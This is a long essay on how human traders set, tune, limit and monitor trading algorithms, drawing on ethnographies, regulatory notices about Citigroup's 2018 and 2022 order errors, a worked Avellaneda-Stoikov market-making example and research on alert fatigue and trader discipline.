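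Kandasamy and colleagues infer that the market weeds out traders who sense their bodies poorly. Their data cannot establish this, because they tested each man only once and did not test traders who had left. The reported sample sizes imply that the least experienced group had five members and the most experienced had eight. They acknowledge that successful traders might have more time to get fit, which could improve their scores, although the link remained when they controlled for heart rate and body mass index.

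In a second test, the traders judged whether a series of tones was in time with their own heartbeats. Their scores were unrelated to their counting-test scores, their profits or their years of experience. If both tests measure the same ability, both should predict success, but only the counting test did. A later review, *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making*, finds the link between counting scores and success credible because it fits with brain research, but acknowledges that the correlation alone could have been due to chance. The traders took the tests at rest, so the study did not show a bodily signal guiding an actual trade.

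### When algorithms post the quotes

Most of these skills assume that people place the orders. Knorr Cetina's 2016 conference paper, *What if the Screens Went Black? The Coming of Software Agents*, considers what happens when they do not. If the screens in Zurich had gone black in 1996, the dealers would have had to go back to the telephone. Trading algorithms would carry on because they work from the exchange's messages, not a display, although the people supervising them would be unable to see.

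Even a working screen leaves out most of the market. According to MacKenzie, a data company recorded a peak of 10.6 million messages a second on December 7, 2016, in just one of the New Jersey data centres where US shares trade. A person can only read a summary of so many messages. Knorr Cetina explains in *Karin Knorr Cetina: An Interview with Alex Preda* (2021) that she has since moved from studying displays to studying algorithms as "agentic media".

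High-frequency traders remark that the order book shows trades but no intentions. Zaloom's colleagues could not see intentions either, so they imagined them. Their guesses had some chance of being right when a jump from 471 to 971 came from one person with a big order. Execution algorithms now hide such jumps, and a trader who tries to call an algorithm's bluff cannot rely on fear to make it withdraw an order. The algorithms that MacKenzie studied respond to patterns, such as a change in the balance of bids and offers or a price movement in a related share, without any account of who is trading.

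It is therefore uncertain how much of a screen dealer's skill is useful to a supervising trader, and none of these studies followed the same people from one job to the other. There are a few clues in Beunza and Stark's study of a trading room where some desks already used automated "robots". A junior trader named Stan typed his clients' conditions into a spreadsheet, and a cell turned cyan when the market met them and dark green when it did not. He still placed each trade himself, but he had done most of the thinking when he entered the conditions, much as a supervising trader does when setting parameters. A trader who used a robot said that the more he looked at his data, the more biased he became. But Lange and von Scheve point out that traders in the same room also adjusted their robots according to the emotions they sensed around them.

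Knowing how a market normally behaves seems the skill most likely to carry over to supervising algorithms. A former dealer who remembers what prices do just before an unemployment report, or how thin trading gets at lunchtime, can notice when an algorithm is running in conditions it was not built for. Skill at reading opponents probably carries over less well, and it could do harm if it makes a supervisor too confident about overruling the software. Seyfert argues that traders now use sound as well as sight to monitor algorithms, and some have become attached to their algorithms as the Zurich dealers were to the market on their screens.

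## Setting, tuning and switching trading algorithms

A supervising trader who notices that a market is behaving unusually can respond only through the available controls. These determine which strategy runs, in which product, when it starts, how wide a spread it quotes, how large a position it may build, and which of the firm's limits the trader may override.

Seyfert gives the fullest account of how traders use trading algorithms. Between 2014 and 2016 he visited 25 companies in Europe, North America and Asia and talked to about 50 people. Most worked at high-frequency firms with between five and a hundred employees that traded their own money. Firms restricted his access to their trading desks, and he does not count how often traders stepped in. But he observed only one case of trading with little or no human supervision, and that was in a slow market.

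### Choosing a strategy and a product

According to Seyfert, most automated trading systems contain hundreds of algorithms written for different market situations. If prices stop fitting a strategy's model, the trader can change the parameters. He can also switch off the strategy, or a single module of it, while the rest of the system keeps trading.

Brokers choose among execution algorithms too. Marc Lenglet, who did ethnographic fieldwork at a brokerage, wrote in *Conflicting Codes and Codings* (2011) that these algorithms need constant monitoring and sometimes put traders in situations they cannot reverse. A broker who stops a badly chosen algorithm cannot take back the shares it has already sold.

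The most recent evidence comes from the currency market, where funds and companies use algorithms supplied by banks. *Do FX algos need the human touch?* (Tavendale, 2026) cites a report that algorithms now handle more than 90 percent of daily currency volume at some firms. The trader's main choice is between a passive strategy, which leaves orders waiting in the book, and an aggressive one, which trades at once. Xie, whom Tavendale interviewed, thinks human judgement helps most with this choice when conditions change quickly, because the algorithm may not account for political events or a sudden shortage of buyers.

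A sales executive at the British bank NatWest told Tavendale that clients most often want help choosing an algorithm's speed. The speed depends largely on where the algorithm places its child orders (for example, among the waiting bids or halfway between the best bid and the best offer) and which pools of buyers and sellers it sends them to. Another interviewee said that many clients would rather adjust settings like these than redesign the underlying software.

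Data on how clients use algorithms are more useful than sellers' descriptions, because sellers have an interest in calling their algorithms flexible. *FX algo users change tack to navigate market doldrums* reports figures from the analysis firm BestX that show traders moving away from algorithms that spread an order evenly over time and toward more opportunistic ones.

Some banks are taking over the choice that Xie would leave to a person. BNP Paribas has two main currency algorithms, Chameleon and Viper, and both can move between passive and aggressive trading according to the bank's own calculation of market conditions. The bank kept the range small because new clients found it overwhelming to choose among dozens of algorithms, according to FX Algo News' *Acting on a micro level*.

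Traders seem to have less freedom over which products their algorithms trade. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, covers ten firms that trade with their own money. Many of them kept a detailed inventory of their algorithms, recording who could operate each one and in which markets. Many also put an established algorithm through the same review and approval as a new one before using it in a new market, so a trader there could not immediately use an existing algorithm to trade an unfamiliar futures contract.

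Some of the ten firms also required a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm. Such a rule restricts traders more if the firm counts a new spread or position size as a change to the algorithm. At other firms, the inventory of algorithms did not list who could operate each one, so the firm's records left the trader's authority unclear.

### Starting late and quoting wider

Seyfert's clearest example of tuning is the response to a takeover rumour. A trader sees something odd in a share, checks whether the algorithm's last order was correct, and searches the headlines for an outside cause. One high-frequency trader told him that in this situation "your spreads are going to be wider", and that as a last resort the firm would stop quoting the share.

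A market maker risks trading at an old price with someone better informed. Suppose its algorithm offers 1,000 shares at $7.75 just before another company announces a takeover bid at $9 a share. Anyone who knows about the bid will buy, and the market maker will lose $1,250. If the trader had raised the offer to $7.80, the loss would still have been $1,200. A slightly wider spread therefore gives little protection against a buyer who knows the news. It does more to discourage people who are guessing, and the market maker earns a little more from trading with everyone else.

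The same trader did not want to leave the market every time conditions became abnormal. He told Seyfert that panics also bring opportunities, because spreads are different and many people do not know what to do. A trader can reasonably respond to the same headline by widening the spread, withdrawing, or staying to profit from the confusion.

Traders can also hold an algorithm back. On March 6, 2015, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its monthly jobs figures about 62 seconds late. Seyfert points out that an automated system could have started trading on wrong assumptions, and that a trader would have needed to delay it or change its parameters. He took the case from a newspaper report, so it is not evidence of what any trader did that morning. But a person expecting an announcement at a set time can see that it has not arrived, so some interventions are possible at human speed.

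### Deciding how much to risk

Traders may base the size of a position on a view of a company that they can't get from market data. In *Why would you buy an electric car on jetski friday*, the anthropologist Daniel Souleles recorded how one group of traders formed such a view. He spent four weeks in February and May 2019 with a team of options market makers at an American firm he calls TradeCo, typing nearly everything they said. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. The team priced options on 40 to 60 companies, and much of its work was judging how unusual events would affect them.

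Tesla caused the most trouble. Jeff, who led the group, thought the company was badly run and suspected it was disguising repair costs in its accounts. It had a large debt payment due on March 1. Yet its share price, then about $300, hardly reacted to bad news. Another trader, Brandon, believed the shares were worth $100 and was willing to bet on a fall, but wanted Jeff to take responsibility for the idea. Jeff wanted a vote. Tony, who had once been keen on the bet, said he was indifferent.

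The group eventually agreed to risk about $500,000 on a fall in Tesla's shares around the date its debt payment was due. Tesla paid the debt, but the shares dropped by about $40 shortly afterwards, and Souleles thinks the group probably made money. In the longer run the price rose enormously, so the bet may have succeeded because of its timing rather than because Jeff was right about the company.

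Software came in at the end of this process. During the argument, Jeff suggested putting Tesla on "the scanner", a program that searched for good trades based on how the firm valued each share and who the firm thought was trading against it. The valuation still depended on people such as Jeff and Brandon, who could have bet on Tesla's share price falling, bet on it rising or left Tesla alone.

At high-frequency firms, traders more often adjust the size of a position through a limit. Seyfert reports that a trader might raise the limit on the amount of orders if he thought doing so would be profitable. The trader would be making the same kind of judgement as Jeff, though probably much faster and with less discussion.

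### How one setting changes every later trade

*High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008) gives a simple formula for where a market maker should place a bid and an offer if it wants to earn the spread but dislikes the risk of holding shares. The formula serves here only to illustrate what happens when a trader changes a parameter. Neither Seyfert nor Souleles saw it in the field.

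The rule has two steps. The first finds the centre of the two quotes, r, and the second finds the total distance between them:

r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the mid-price, halfway between the market's best bid and best offer.
- q is the inventory, the market maker's position in shares, which is negative if it owes them.
- γ (gamma) is risk aversion, a number that expresses how much the market maker dislikes uncertain profits.
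- σ (sigma) is volatility, a measure of how much the price tends to move.
- T − t is the time left until the end of the trading period, such as a day.
- k describes how quickly trades become rarer as a quote moves away from the mid-price.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the mid-price is 100, the market maker holds three shares, γ is 0.1, σ is 2, k is 1.5, and a quarter of the day remains. The centre is 100 − 3 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.25, or 99.70. The spread is 0.10 + 1.29, or 1.39, split equally around the centre, so the algorithm bids about 99.00 and offers about 100.40. Both quotes are lower than they would be with no inventory, which makes the algorithm more likely to sell and less likely to buy.

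If σ doubles to 4, σ² rises from 4 to 16. The centre falls to 98.80 and the spread grows to 1.69, so the algorithm bids about 97.95 and asks about 99.65. It now offers shares for less than the mid-price. On a real exchange, that sell order would trade immediately with any bid at 99.65 or higher.

This could easily surprise a trader. For example, he might hear a takeover rumour and raise σ to widen his quotes. The spread would grow by only 0.30, while the centre would drop by 0.90. The algorithm would then start selling shares that a takeover would probably make more valuable.

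The trader can avoid this if the software lets him choose a target inventory, which *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning (2025)* includes in its description of the rule. With a target of three shares, the market maker has no excess to sell, so the centre stays at 100. Doubling σ then moves the quotes to about 99.15 and 100.85, as the trader intended. Before changing either setting, he needs to know that the effect of one depends on the other.

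In practice, the trader may be unable to set the volatility, σ. Hummingbot's *Guide to the Avellaneda Stoikov Strategy*, written for users of a cryptocurrency trading program, describes volatility as something the trader does not define. But the user can set γ by hand or let the program calculate it. In the original example, doubling γ to 0.2 would move the quotes to about 98.67 and 100.13.

That one change affects all the trades that follow. If distance from the mid-price affects trading as the formula assumes, the old setting would at first make the algorithm sell about 2.5 shares for each one it bought, and the new setting about six. The imbalance shrinks as the inventory falls, and reverses if the market maker ends up owing shares.

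The trader must also decide how much risk to take when using the formula. Avellaneda and Stoikov ran 1,000 simulations of their formula and of a simpler strategy that always centred its quotes on the mid-price. The simpler strategy earned more on average, but its results varied more, and a firm cannot settle by calculation which it should prefer.

Real systems need more than this rule. *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model (2019)* points out that it ignores the smallest permitted price step, an order's size and place in the queue, and the exchange's fees. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets (2025)* adapts the rule by adding a cap on inventory and a filter that widens or withdraws the quotes when orders become lopsided. Each addition gives traders another setting to adjust or, if the firm fixes its value, takes a decision away from them.

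### Limits the trader can and cannot override

Firms put limits around these settings, and other staff often set those limits. The traders Seyfert describes could override some limits on orders but not certain protective functions, a few of which the exchanges monitored. The FCA found that at many of the firms in its 2025 review, an order that breached a control could not leave the firm's own computers.

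An error at Citigroup's London trading arm on May 2, 2022 is the best-documented case of both kinds of limit in use. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for the order's value. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of orders in 349 shares worth $444 billion. A data feed was unavailable that morning, so the one value the trader checked appeared as minus 58 million, which looked right.

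The order system had these limits:

| What the system checked | Kind of limit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the order in each share | Hard | $2 billion |
| Number of shares in each order | Hard | 200 million |
| Value of the whole basket | Soft | $100 million |
| Value of the order in each share | Soft | $50 million |
| Order in each share, compared with average daily trading | Soft | 30 percent |

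The hard limits stopped 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion. The trader then had to deal with the soft limits. A single window listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), Britain's other main financial supervisor, counted 65 hard warnings among them in its *Final Notice* (2024). The warning about the whole basket did not give the basket's value, because the system lacked the market data to calculate it.

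The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and clicked to override without reading the whole list. A last window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". An execution algorithm began to sell, and had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader found the mistake and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes later.

In principle the trader had a great deal of discretion, since one click overrode 646 soft warnings, but dismissing warnings without reading them involves no judgement about them. The FCA found that the design of the window was partly to blame. A better design might not have been enough, though, because the trader also accepted the final window, which showed the correct total.

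A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped every order. Citigroup's New York desk had been under such a limit since 2013, and London got one 11 days after the error. The London limit was $4 billion, about 69 times the sale the trader had intended.

### How much choice this leaves

The $4 billion figure suggests that some hard limits barely restrict ordinary judgement. A limit that high catches gross errors but does not affect a trader who wants to sell $58 million or $100 million. A tight inventory cap is more restrictive, because a market maker may reach it several times a day. Approval rules can restrict a trader more than either, since they can prevent him from moving an algorithm to another market at all.

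Within those boundaries, a supervising trader's decision can have a wider effect than a screen trader's click to buy 500 shares, because changing γ alters the terms of every trade until the next change. Traders therefore have a strong reason not to adjust too often, but many find it hard to hold back.

A more serious objection is that the trader may not know the code. Seyfert found that, because high-frequency firms divide the work, the trader at the screen might know little about the algorithm's code, although he had to know what behaviour to expect from it. That is enough for many decisions. A trader can stop quoting a share before a takeover announcement without having read the code. His ignorance matters when he changes one parameter and the result depends on others, as with volatility and inventory in the example. If he expects a wider spread and gets a sale, he has changed what the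 firm trades without really choosing to. He could learn how the settings interact through practice or a simulator, so he needs to understand the algorithm's behaviour well but doesn't need to be able to program it.

Souleles is more pessimistic, arguing that traders who supervise algorithms have less and less control over what the algorithms do, particularly once the algorithms react to one another. He may be right about the market as a whole, but the traders he watched were free to choose their own position in Tesla. They complained that the share price did not reflect their reasoning, and pit traders could have made the same complaint. Traders can have little influence over prices and still have wide discretion over what their own firm buys and sells.

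Some of this discretion may not last, because it exists only where automation takes too much work. One of Seyfert's interviewees said that models worked well for the standard 95 percent of situations, and asked whether it made sense to spend 80 percent of one's time on the last one percent. If software becomes easier to write and test, firms will have less reason to leave unusual cases to a person. A rule such as "double the spread when a takeover rumour appears" is easy to automate once a program can recognize the rumour. Jeff's argument with his colleagues about Tesla would be harder to automate, because they disagreed about what the company was worth and who should answer for the loss if they were wrong.

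## Watching algorithms: screens, sounds and alerts

Once a supervising trader has chosen an algorithm's settings, most of the job is watching it trade. Seyfert, who gives the closest account of this work, reports that most of the firms he talked to traded in both Europe and North America, so they staffed their desks for thirteen hours, from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. GMT. At the more complex operations, three crews worked in turn, and a trader could not leave for lunch or the toilet until a replacement had taken his seat.

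Seyfert learned how tightly the traders' days were scheduled when he interviewed one firm's head of trading during the lunch break. The head of trading also organized the crew changes, and his traders grew irritated as the interview shortened their time off. In the 1990s, Zurich currency dealers had simply asked a colleague to watch the screen when they stepped out.

### A round of the windows

The trader faces several monitors, sometimes curved around his body, each with several windows open. The windows show market movements, the firm's trades, profits and losses, internal e-mail, a log of the network connections, news headlines and comments on Twitter. Nobody can read all of this at once, so the trader's eyes follow a regular path between windows. The firms treated their screen arrangements as secrets, and Seyfert doesn't describe the layouts or the exact path.

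When a trader checks his windows in a regular order, he may not notice a change in one he has just checked until he returns to it. Some firms therefore use sounds to interrupt him.

In one trading room, Seyfert heard the sounds of steamboats, bullhorns and car horns. A doorbell might signal a small trade, a steam engine a large one, and a siren an order that the algorithm had sent and immediately cancelled. Other sounds indicated which strategy was running or warned of an error. Each firm creates its own code, mostly from sounds in commercial software. One firm switched from animal noises to industrial ones after its traders complained that they felt as if they were in a zoo.

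MarketSound had imitated a crowd for former floor traders. These newer sounds mostly report what the firm's own software is doing, and they also reach people who are not at a screen. One head of trading followed the day's trading from an office next to the trading desk. During his first interview with Seyfert, he pointed to the low signals in the background as a sign that the market was slow. During a later interview, an algorithm sold about 1,500 lots (contracts) and set off the sound for that event. He jumped up and went to check the trade with the person at the screen.

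This episode is good evidence that a supervisor can notice an important trade without looking, even during a conversation. But the algorithm had already sold the contracts when he heard the sound, so he could only affect what it did next. He also could not tell from the sound whether the sale was a mistake, so he had to go and ask.

Such sounds cover only the events that someone thought to include. A quiet room may mean that the market is slow or that the program that plays the sounds has stopped working.

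### The costs of consciousness

Beverungen and Lange (2018) argue in *Cognition in High-frequency Trading* that traders know conscious attention is slow and limited, and develop ways of staying aware that allow for these "costs of consciousness". They think some media theorists portray traders as too passive. These theorists argue that computers can influence people during the "missing half-second" between an event and their awareness of it, before they can reflect, and high-frequency trading is one of their standard examples.

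Beverungen and Lange draw on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who in *The Cognitive Nonconscious and Automated Trading Algorithms* reserves the word "thought" for conscious activity and uses "cognition" for any process that interprets information in a context that gives it meaning. An algorithm that reads a price change and cancels an order is cognitive in this sense, although it is not conscious. It acts on its own for milliseconds at a time, while the trader works much more slowly. A sensible trader would leave single orders to the algorithm and watch for things that last long enough to notice, such as a position that keeps growing.

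The second part of Beverungen and Lange's argument explains why firms still need people to watch the algorithms. Every calculation takes time, so an algorithm that competes on speed has to be simple, or in their words necessarily stupid. A simple algorithm cannot recognize a situation that its designers did not foresee, so a person has to. In *Algorithmic Trading, Artificial Intelligence and the Politics of Cognition*, Beverungen (2019) repeats the point and adds that the traders in Lange's fieldwork expected artificial intelligence to take years to become relevant to high-frequency trading. Firms have since added artificial intelligence to their trading software, which weakens the argument wherever the software is no longer simple.

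One of Beverungen's own examples suggests that traders didn't watch their algorithms only because the programs were simple. Haim Bodek's firm Trading Machines, which operated from 2007 to 2011, used expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists. Its software was more sophisticated than the fastest firms' software, but much slower. Yet Bodek never left his seat during the trading day, even to go to the bathroom, according to a book by the journalist Scott Patterson that Beverungen cites. Bodek apparently trusted his own judgement more than he trusted any program.

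### Perceiving, understanding and anticipating

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and with each other, divide situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The fieldwork shows that traders still perceive what is happening, but less fully. They can tell when a strategy has started, an algorithm has made a large sale, or a connection has failed. They do not see every order and may not know what they are trading, like the man who did not recognize the symbol for Astoria.

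There is also fairly good evidence that traders try to understand what they perceive. For example, they look for a cause when a share behaves oddly. Seyfert says they have to know which market conditions an algorithm suits so they can tell when those conditions have changed. However, he did not test how often their explanations were right, and a trader with a convincing headline could easily miss a fault in the software.

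The ethnographies contain the least evidence on anticipation. Traders anticipate the market when they prepare for a scheduled announcement or widen their spreads after hearing a takeover rumour. A supervising trader also has to predict what the algorithm will do, which is harder when several settings interact. The ethnographies contain no test of how well traders do this.

*A taxonomy and rating system to measure situation awareness in resuscitation teams* cites an analysis by Schulz and colleagues of 200 critical incidents in anaesthesia and critical care, which found errors of situational awareness in 81.5 percent of them. Errors of perception were the most common, at 38 percent of incidents, followed by errors of understanding at 31.5 percent and anticipation at 12 percent. If trading is similar, more than half of these errors would remain even with perfect sounds and alerts, because staff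 would notice the event but misread it or fail to see where it was leading. The proportions probably differ, since an anaesthetist watches one patient and a trader may watch hundreds of algorithms.

### Long watches and false alarms

People get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In Britain in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper from the early 1980s that Seyfert draws on, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied such findings to industrial control rooms. She concluded that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore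 has to do the monitoring, and she asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

If three crews divided thirteen hours equally, each would watch for four hours and twenty minutes, much longer than Bainbridge's half hour. But Seyfert's traders had news to read, sounds to interpret and settings to change, so the comparison with Mackworth's dial fits a slow afternoon better than a volatile morning. No ethnographer in this literature measured how many faults traders missed early and late in a shift, so the claim that their vigilance declines is an inference from research in laboratories and control rooms.

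Alert fatigue is a separate problem. People who receive many false or unimportant alerts begin to ignore them, including the few that matter. Even an accurate alarm can produce mostly false alerts if real faults are rare. Suppose that one event in 10,000 is a real fault, and that an alarm catches 99 percent of faults but also goes off for 1 percent of normal events. A million events would produce these results:

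| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal event | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, just under 1 percent, are real. If one event occurred every second, the trader would hear an alarm about every 100 seconds and a real one about every two hours and 48 minutes.

Catching the last missed fault would hardly change this. The firm would have to reduce the false alarms, usually by making the alarm less sensitive. Suppose a less sensitive version went off for only one normal event in 10,000 but caught only 80 percent of the faults. It would produce about 180 alarms, nearly half of them real, but would miss 20 faults instead of one. Which version is better depends on how much an unnoticed fault costs and on whether anyone would still take alarms seriously after thousands of false ones.

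Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied that second question in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*. Most of the students in their laboratory experiment responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Someone who did the same with the first alarm in the example would ignore 99 percent of its warnings. The students had no money at stake, and a trader who could lose millions might check more often. Seyfert's head of trading did not ignore the sound for a large sale, though distinct sounds for each kind of event may cause less alert fatigue than a single alarm for everything.

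### Incidents and near misses

For *Human factors in financial trading*, Leaver and Reader (2016) set up a reporting system at a leading energy trading company. Staff used a web form to describe mishaps in their own words, anonymously if they wished. Leaver and Reader then classified 750 incidents by the human problems behind them. As a check, 19 experienced members of the trading staff also classified 20 incidents, and the results were consistent enough for Leaver and Reader to consider the categories reliable.

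Slips and lapses, such as typing an extra zero or forgetting to record a deal, played a part in 61 percent of the incidents, problems with situational awareness in 51 percent, and problems with teamwork in 40 percent. An incident can have several causes. In the most serious incidents, situational awareness and teamwork were the most common problems, possibly because a typing error usually becomes expensive only if nobody notices it or the person who notices doesn't tell anyone.

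About 1 percent of trades led to a reported incident, which implies roughly 75,000 trades. The true rate was probably higher, because staff could not report errors they never discovered and did not have to report those they did. Hindsight may also have inflated the figure for situational awareness, since people who read a report of something that went wrong can easily decide that someone should have seen it coming.

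Reader (2018), in *Near misses in financial trading*, later analysed 1,000 near misses, or errors that did no damage, that a trading organization had collected with the same system. Slips and lapses contributed to 52 percent of them, and problems between people and computers to 21 percent. Teamwork helped to catch the error in 65 percent of cases and situational awareness in 46 percent. Staff used these two skills most often whatever the cause of the error.

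Neither study focused on people who supervise algorithms, so the percentages may not apply to them. Still, the finding about teamwork fits what Seyfert saw when the head of trading left his office to question a colleague. It also suggests a risk in cutting staff at a trading desk, because a firm that needs fewer people to make trades may still need a second person to notice that something looks wrong.

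### Two sets of eyes by law

The EU's rule on algorithmic trading, Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, has applied since January 2018. Under Article 16, a firm must monitor its algorithms in real time for signs of disorderly trading whenever it is sending orders to a market. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk-control function must do this monitoring. The risk-control function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge him. The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event, and staff must respond in good time. Britain kept a version of the rule when it left the EU.

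In 2018, Citigroup's London trading arm set up a team to meet the requirement for independent monitoring, according to the FCA. The same year, staff at the firm saw an alert but misunderstood it, which proved expensive. In May, a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares of a company from another bank to Citigroup. The firm planned to do this by buying and selling the same number of shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than its €20 million limit.

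The staff who handled rejected orders saw the alert about the purchase but did not see the one about the sale until the closing auction was over. They split the purchase in two and sent the first part, an order for 2,000,000 shares with no price limit, to the auction. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning and left Citigroup with a loss of $2.7 million. The PRA found that the monitoring system neither linked related orders nor ranked alerts by size, so staff dealt with the alerts one after another. The trader had not told them that the two orders belonged together.

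### The Citigroup order of May 2022

A much larger error tested the same firm's monitoring on May 2, 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares clicked past a list of 711 warnings, and orders worth $189 billion reached an execution algorithm.

It was a public holiday in Britain, and the team that normally monitored orders from Citigroup's own traders was on scheduled leave. A desk that usually watched clients' orders was covering for it.

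| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The covering desk takes over the monitoring |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the order |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the soft warnings |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | The system issues 284 alerts, one for each order worth more than $25 million |
| Within five minutes of the first sales | An index of European shares falls to just over 4 percent below its previous close |
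| 09:07 | The trader notices a wrong figure on a risk display |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | The independent monitoring team e-mails the covering desk |
| About four hours later | The team has received no reply and tries again |

The 284 alerts appeared almost at once, and the display showed that they all came from one desk and one trader. In that respect it was better than the 2018 system. The covering desk did not pass the alerts on, though its staff noticed that the market was falling. They phoned other trading desks, searched the newswires for a cause and answered clients' questions, although the evidence that Citigroup was selling was on their own system.

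Alert fatigue may explain this, but the regulators' account of the morning does not establish it. The covering desk may not have noticed the alerts, or it may have seen them and not connected them with the fall in the market. It was also new to the task, having been responsible for these orders for less than nine minutes when the alerts arrived. Bainbridge observed that control-room operators come in 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing.

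Similar failures occur in other industries. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on crews who work at a distance from each other, discusses accidents involving two warships, the USS Fitzgerald and the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad. In the review's interpretation, the crews had enough data on their radar and other displays but never formed a shared understanding from it that they could act on. This closely matches what happened at the covering desk.

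As the algorithm worked, Citigroup's system suspended many of the orders and sent out 234 alerts because of the rate of messages, but the independent team's monitoring program filtered out 226 of them. Filtering is a common remedy for alert fatigue, but here it removed nearly all the signs of a real emergency. Staff also sometimes fail to act on the messages that do reach them. Employees of the trading firm Knight Capital overlooked automatic e-mails about a fault before its disastrous losses in 2012.

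One automatic control had also become less sensitive. It suspended trading in a share if the price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On the morning of the error, the control stopped eight orders worth $2.4 billion. The FCA concluded that it would have stopped more at the old threshold.

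At 09:07, the trader opened a risk display to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. Instead of a positive position of $1.075 billion, it showed a negative one of $800 million, which was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and cancelled the order after several attempts, but Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader knew what the position ought to be and could see at a glance that it was wrong. The people whose job was to monitor the order saw a falling market but had no particular figure in mind. But an expectation can also hide an error. Thirteen minutes earlier, the same trader had expected to see 58 million and accepted minus 58 million.

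## Emotional discipline and attachment to algorithms

Sellers and users of automated trading promised it would take emotion out of the job. The Kyte Group advertised its trading systems that way. Rishi Narang, who co-founded a high-frequency firm, wrote in a handbook that automation removed greed, fear and indiscipline from investment decisions. Seyfert, who quotes both, often heard the same belief in his fieldwork. One German trader told him he had turned to mathematical models in the 1990s because he distrusted the euphoria over computer networks and the internet.

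The promise of emotional discipline has some basis. Many people sell winning investments too early and keep losing ones too long, a habit known as the disposition effect. MacKenzie writes that even professionals hold on to securities they would never consider buying, because selling would turn a paper loss into a real one. *Enhancing Forex Forecasting Accuracy* (2025) cites large studies in which algorithms were mostly free of this habit.

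Trading software can still behave much like a frightened or undisciplined trader. An essay in the scholarly magazine Limn gives the example of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. As prices fell, many algorithms that normally quoted prices left the market.

The latest promise of discipline concerns trading agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes discipline as what people are worst at in trading and what programmable AI can be best at. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) examined 6,400 trades by such agents, most of them with simulated money. In 43 percent of the trades, the position was up at least 3 percent at some point in the first day, but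 nearly half of those trades ended in a loss. Failing to take a profit evidently has causes other than fear and greed.

### The urge to adjust

People who supervise algorithms still have feelings about them. For *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity* (2017), Christian Borch and Ann-Christina Lange interviewed high-frequency traders, observed them at work and read how-to books on the business. They found that traders had to work to keep their emotions from interfering with their algorithms.

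Traders struggled not to over-adjust their algorithms. They were tempted to change the spread or position limit to make an algorithm more cautious after a loss, or to let it take more risk after a gain. Some left their desks so that they could not tinker. That only makes sense if a colleague keeps watching, since a trader who is away from the desk cannot see a fault.

Borch and Lange also found traders who let a failing algorithm run because they had written it themselves. Telling traders to leave their algorithms alone would help with the first problem and make this one worse.

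Both findings are believable, partly because they are unflattering to the people who reported them. But interviews cannot show how often traders gave in to these temptations or what it cost them, and how-to books describe how traders should behave. Borch and Lange also wrote the study of traders' rhythms, with Kristian Bondo Hansen, so the two papers come from overlapping teams.

Limited evidence suggests that interfering with a trading algorithm may make a profit less likely. In an earlier trial that Barton and colleagues describe, 3,505 users gave AI agents real money to trade for 21 days. Users could adjust settings such as risk and trade size with sliders, and could also instruct their agents by chat. Of the 87 who never used the chat, 41 percent made a profit, compared with 16 percent of all users. However, these 87 chose not to chat, so they may have differed from the others in other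 ways, and they could still adjust the sliders as often as they liked.

### Four techniques of self-discipline

Traders needed discipline long before they used algorithms. Zaloom found that traders in Chicago and London used four techniques to maintain it. They kept their outside lives separate from their trading, limited how much losses affected them, refused to connect one trade to the next in a story of success or failure, and focused on the present moment.

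Traders counted gains and losses in ticks, rather than in money they might spend, to shut out the rest of life. One manager said he could always tell when a trader was having marital trouble, because the trader's trades became erratic. The London managers in *Out of the Pits* preferred to hire single people, who would not be worrying about paying for a wife's car or a family holiday. Traders who supervise algorithms may find it harder to keep work separate from the rest of life, since those in the study of rhythms received their algorithms' warnings on their phones.

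Disciplined traders were supposed to take a loss and move on, but those who supervise algorithms are often supposed to do nothing about a loss, because a sound strategy will have many of them. Traders said that someone who clung irrationally to a position was "married" to it. In the Chicago pits, other traders hummed Mendelssohn's wedding march at him, and a manager of screen traders hissed "Wishing, hoping, and praying" into one offender's ear. Colleagues will find it harder to tell when a trader is "married" to an algorithm, since someone who keeps a bad one running out of pride looks the same as someone who is patiently following the plan.

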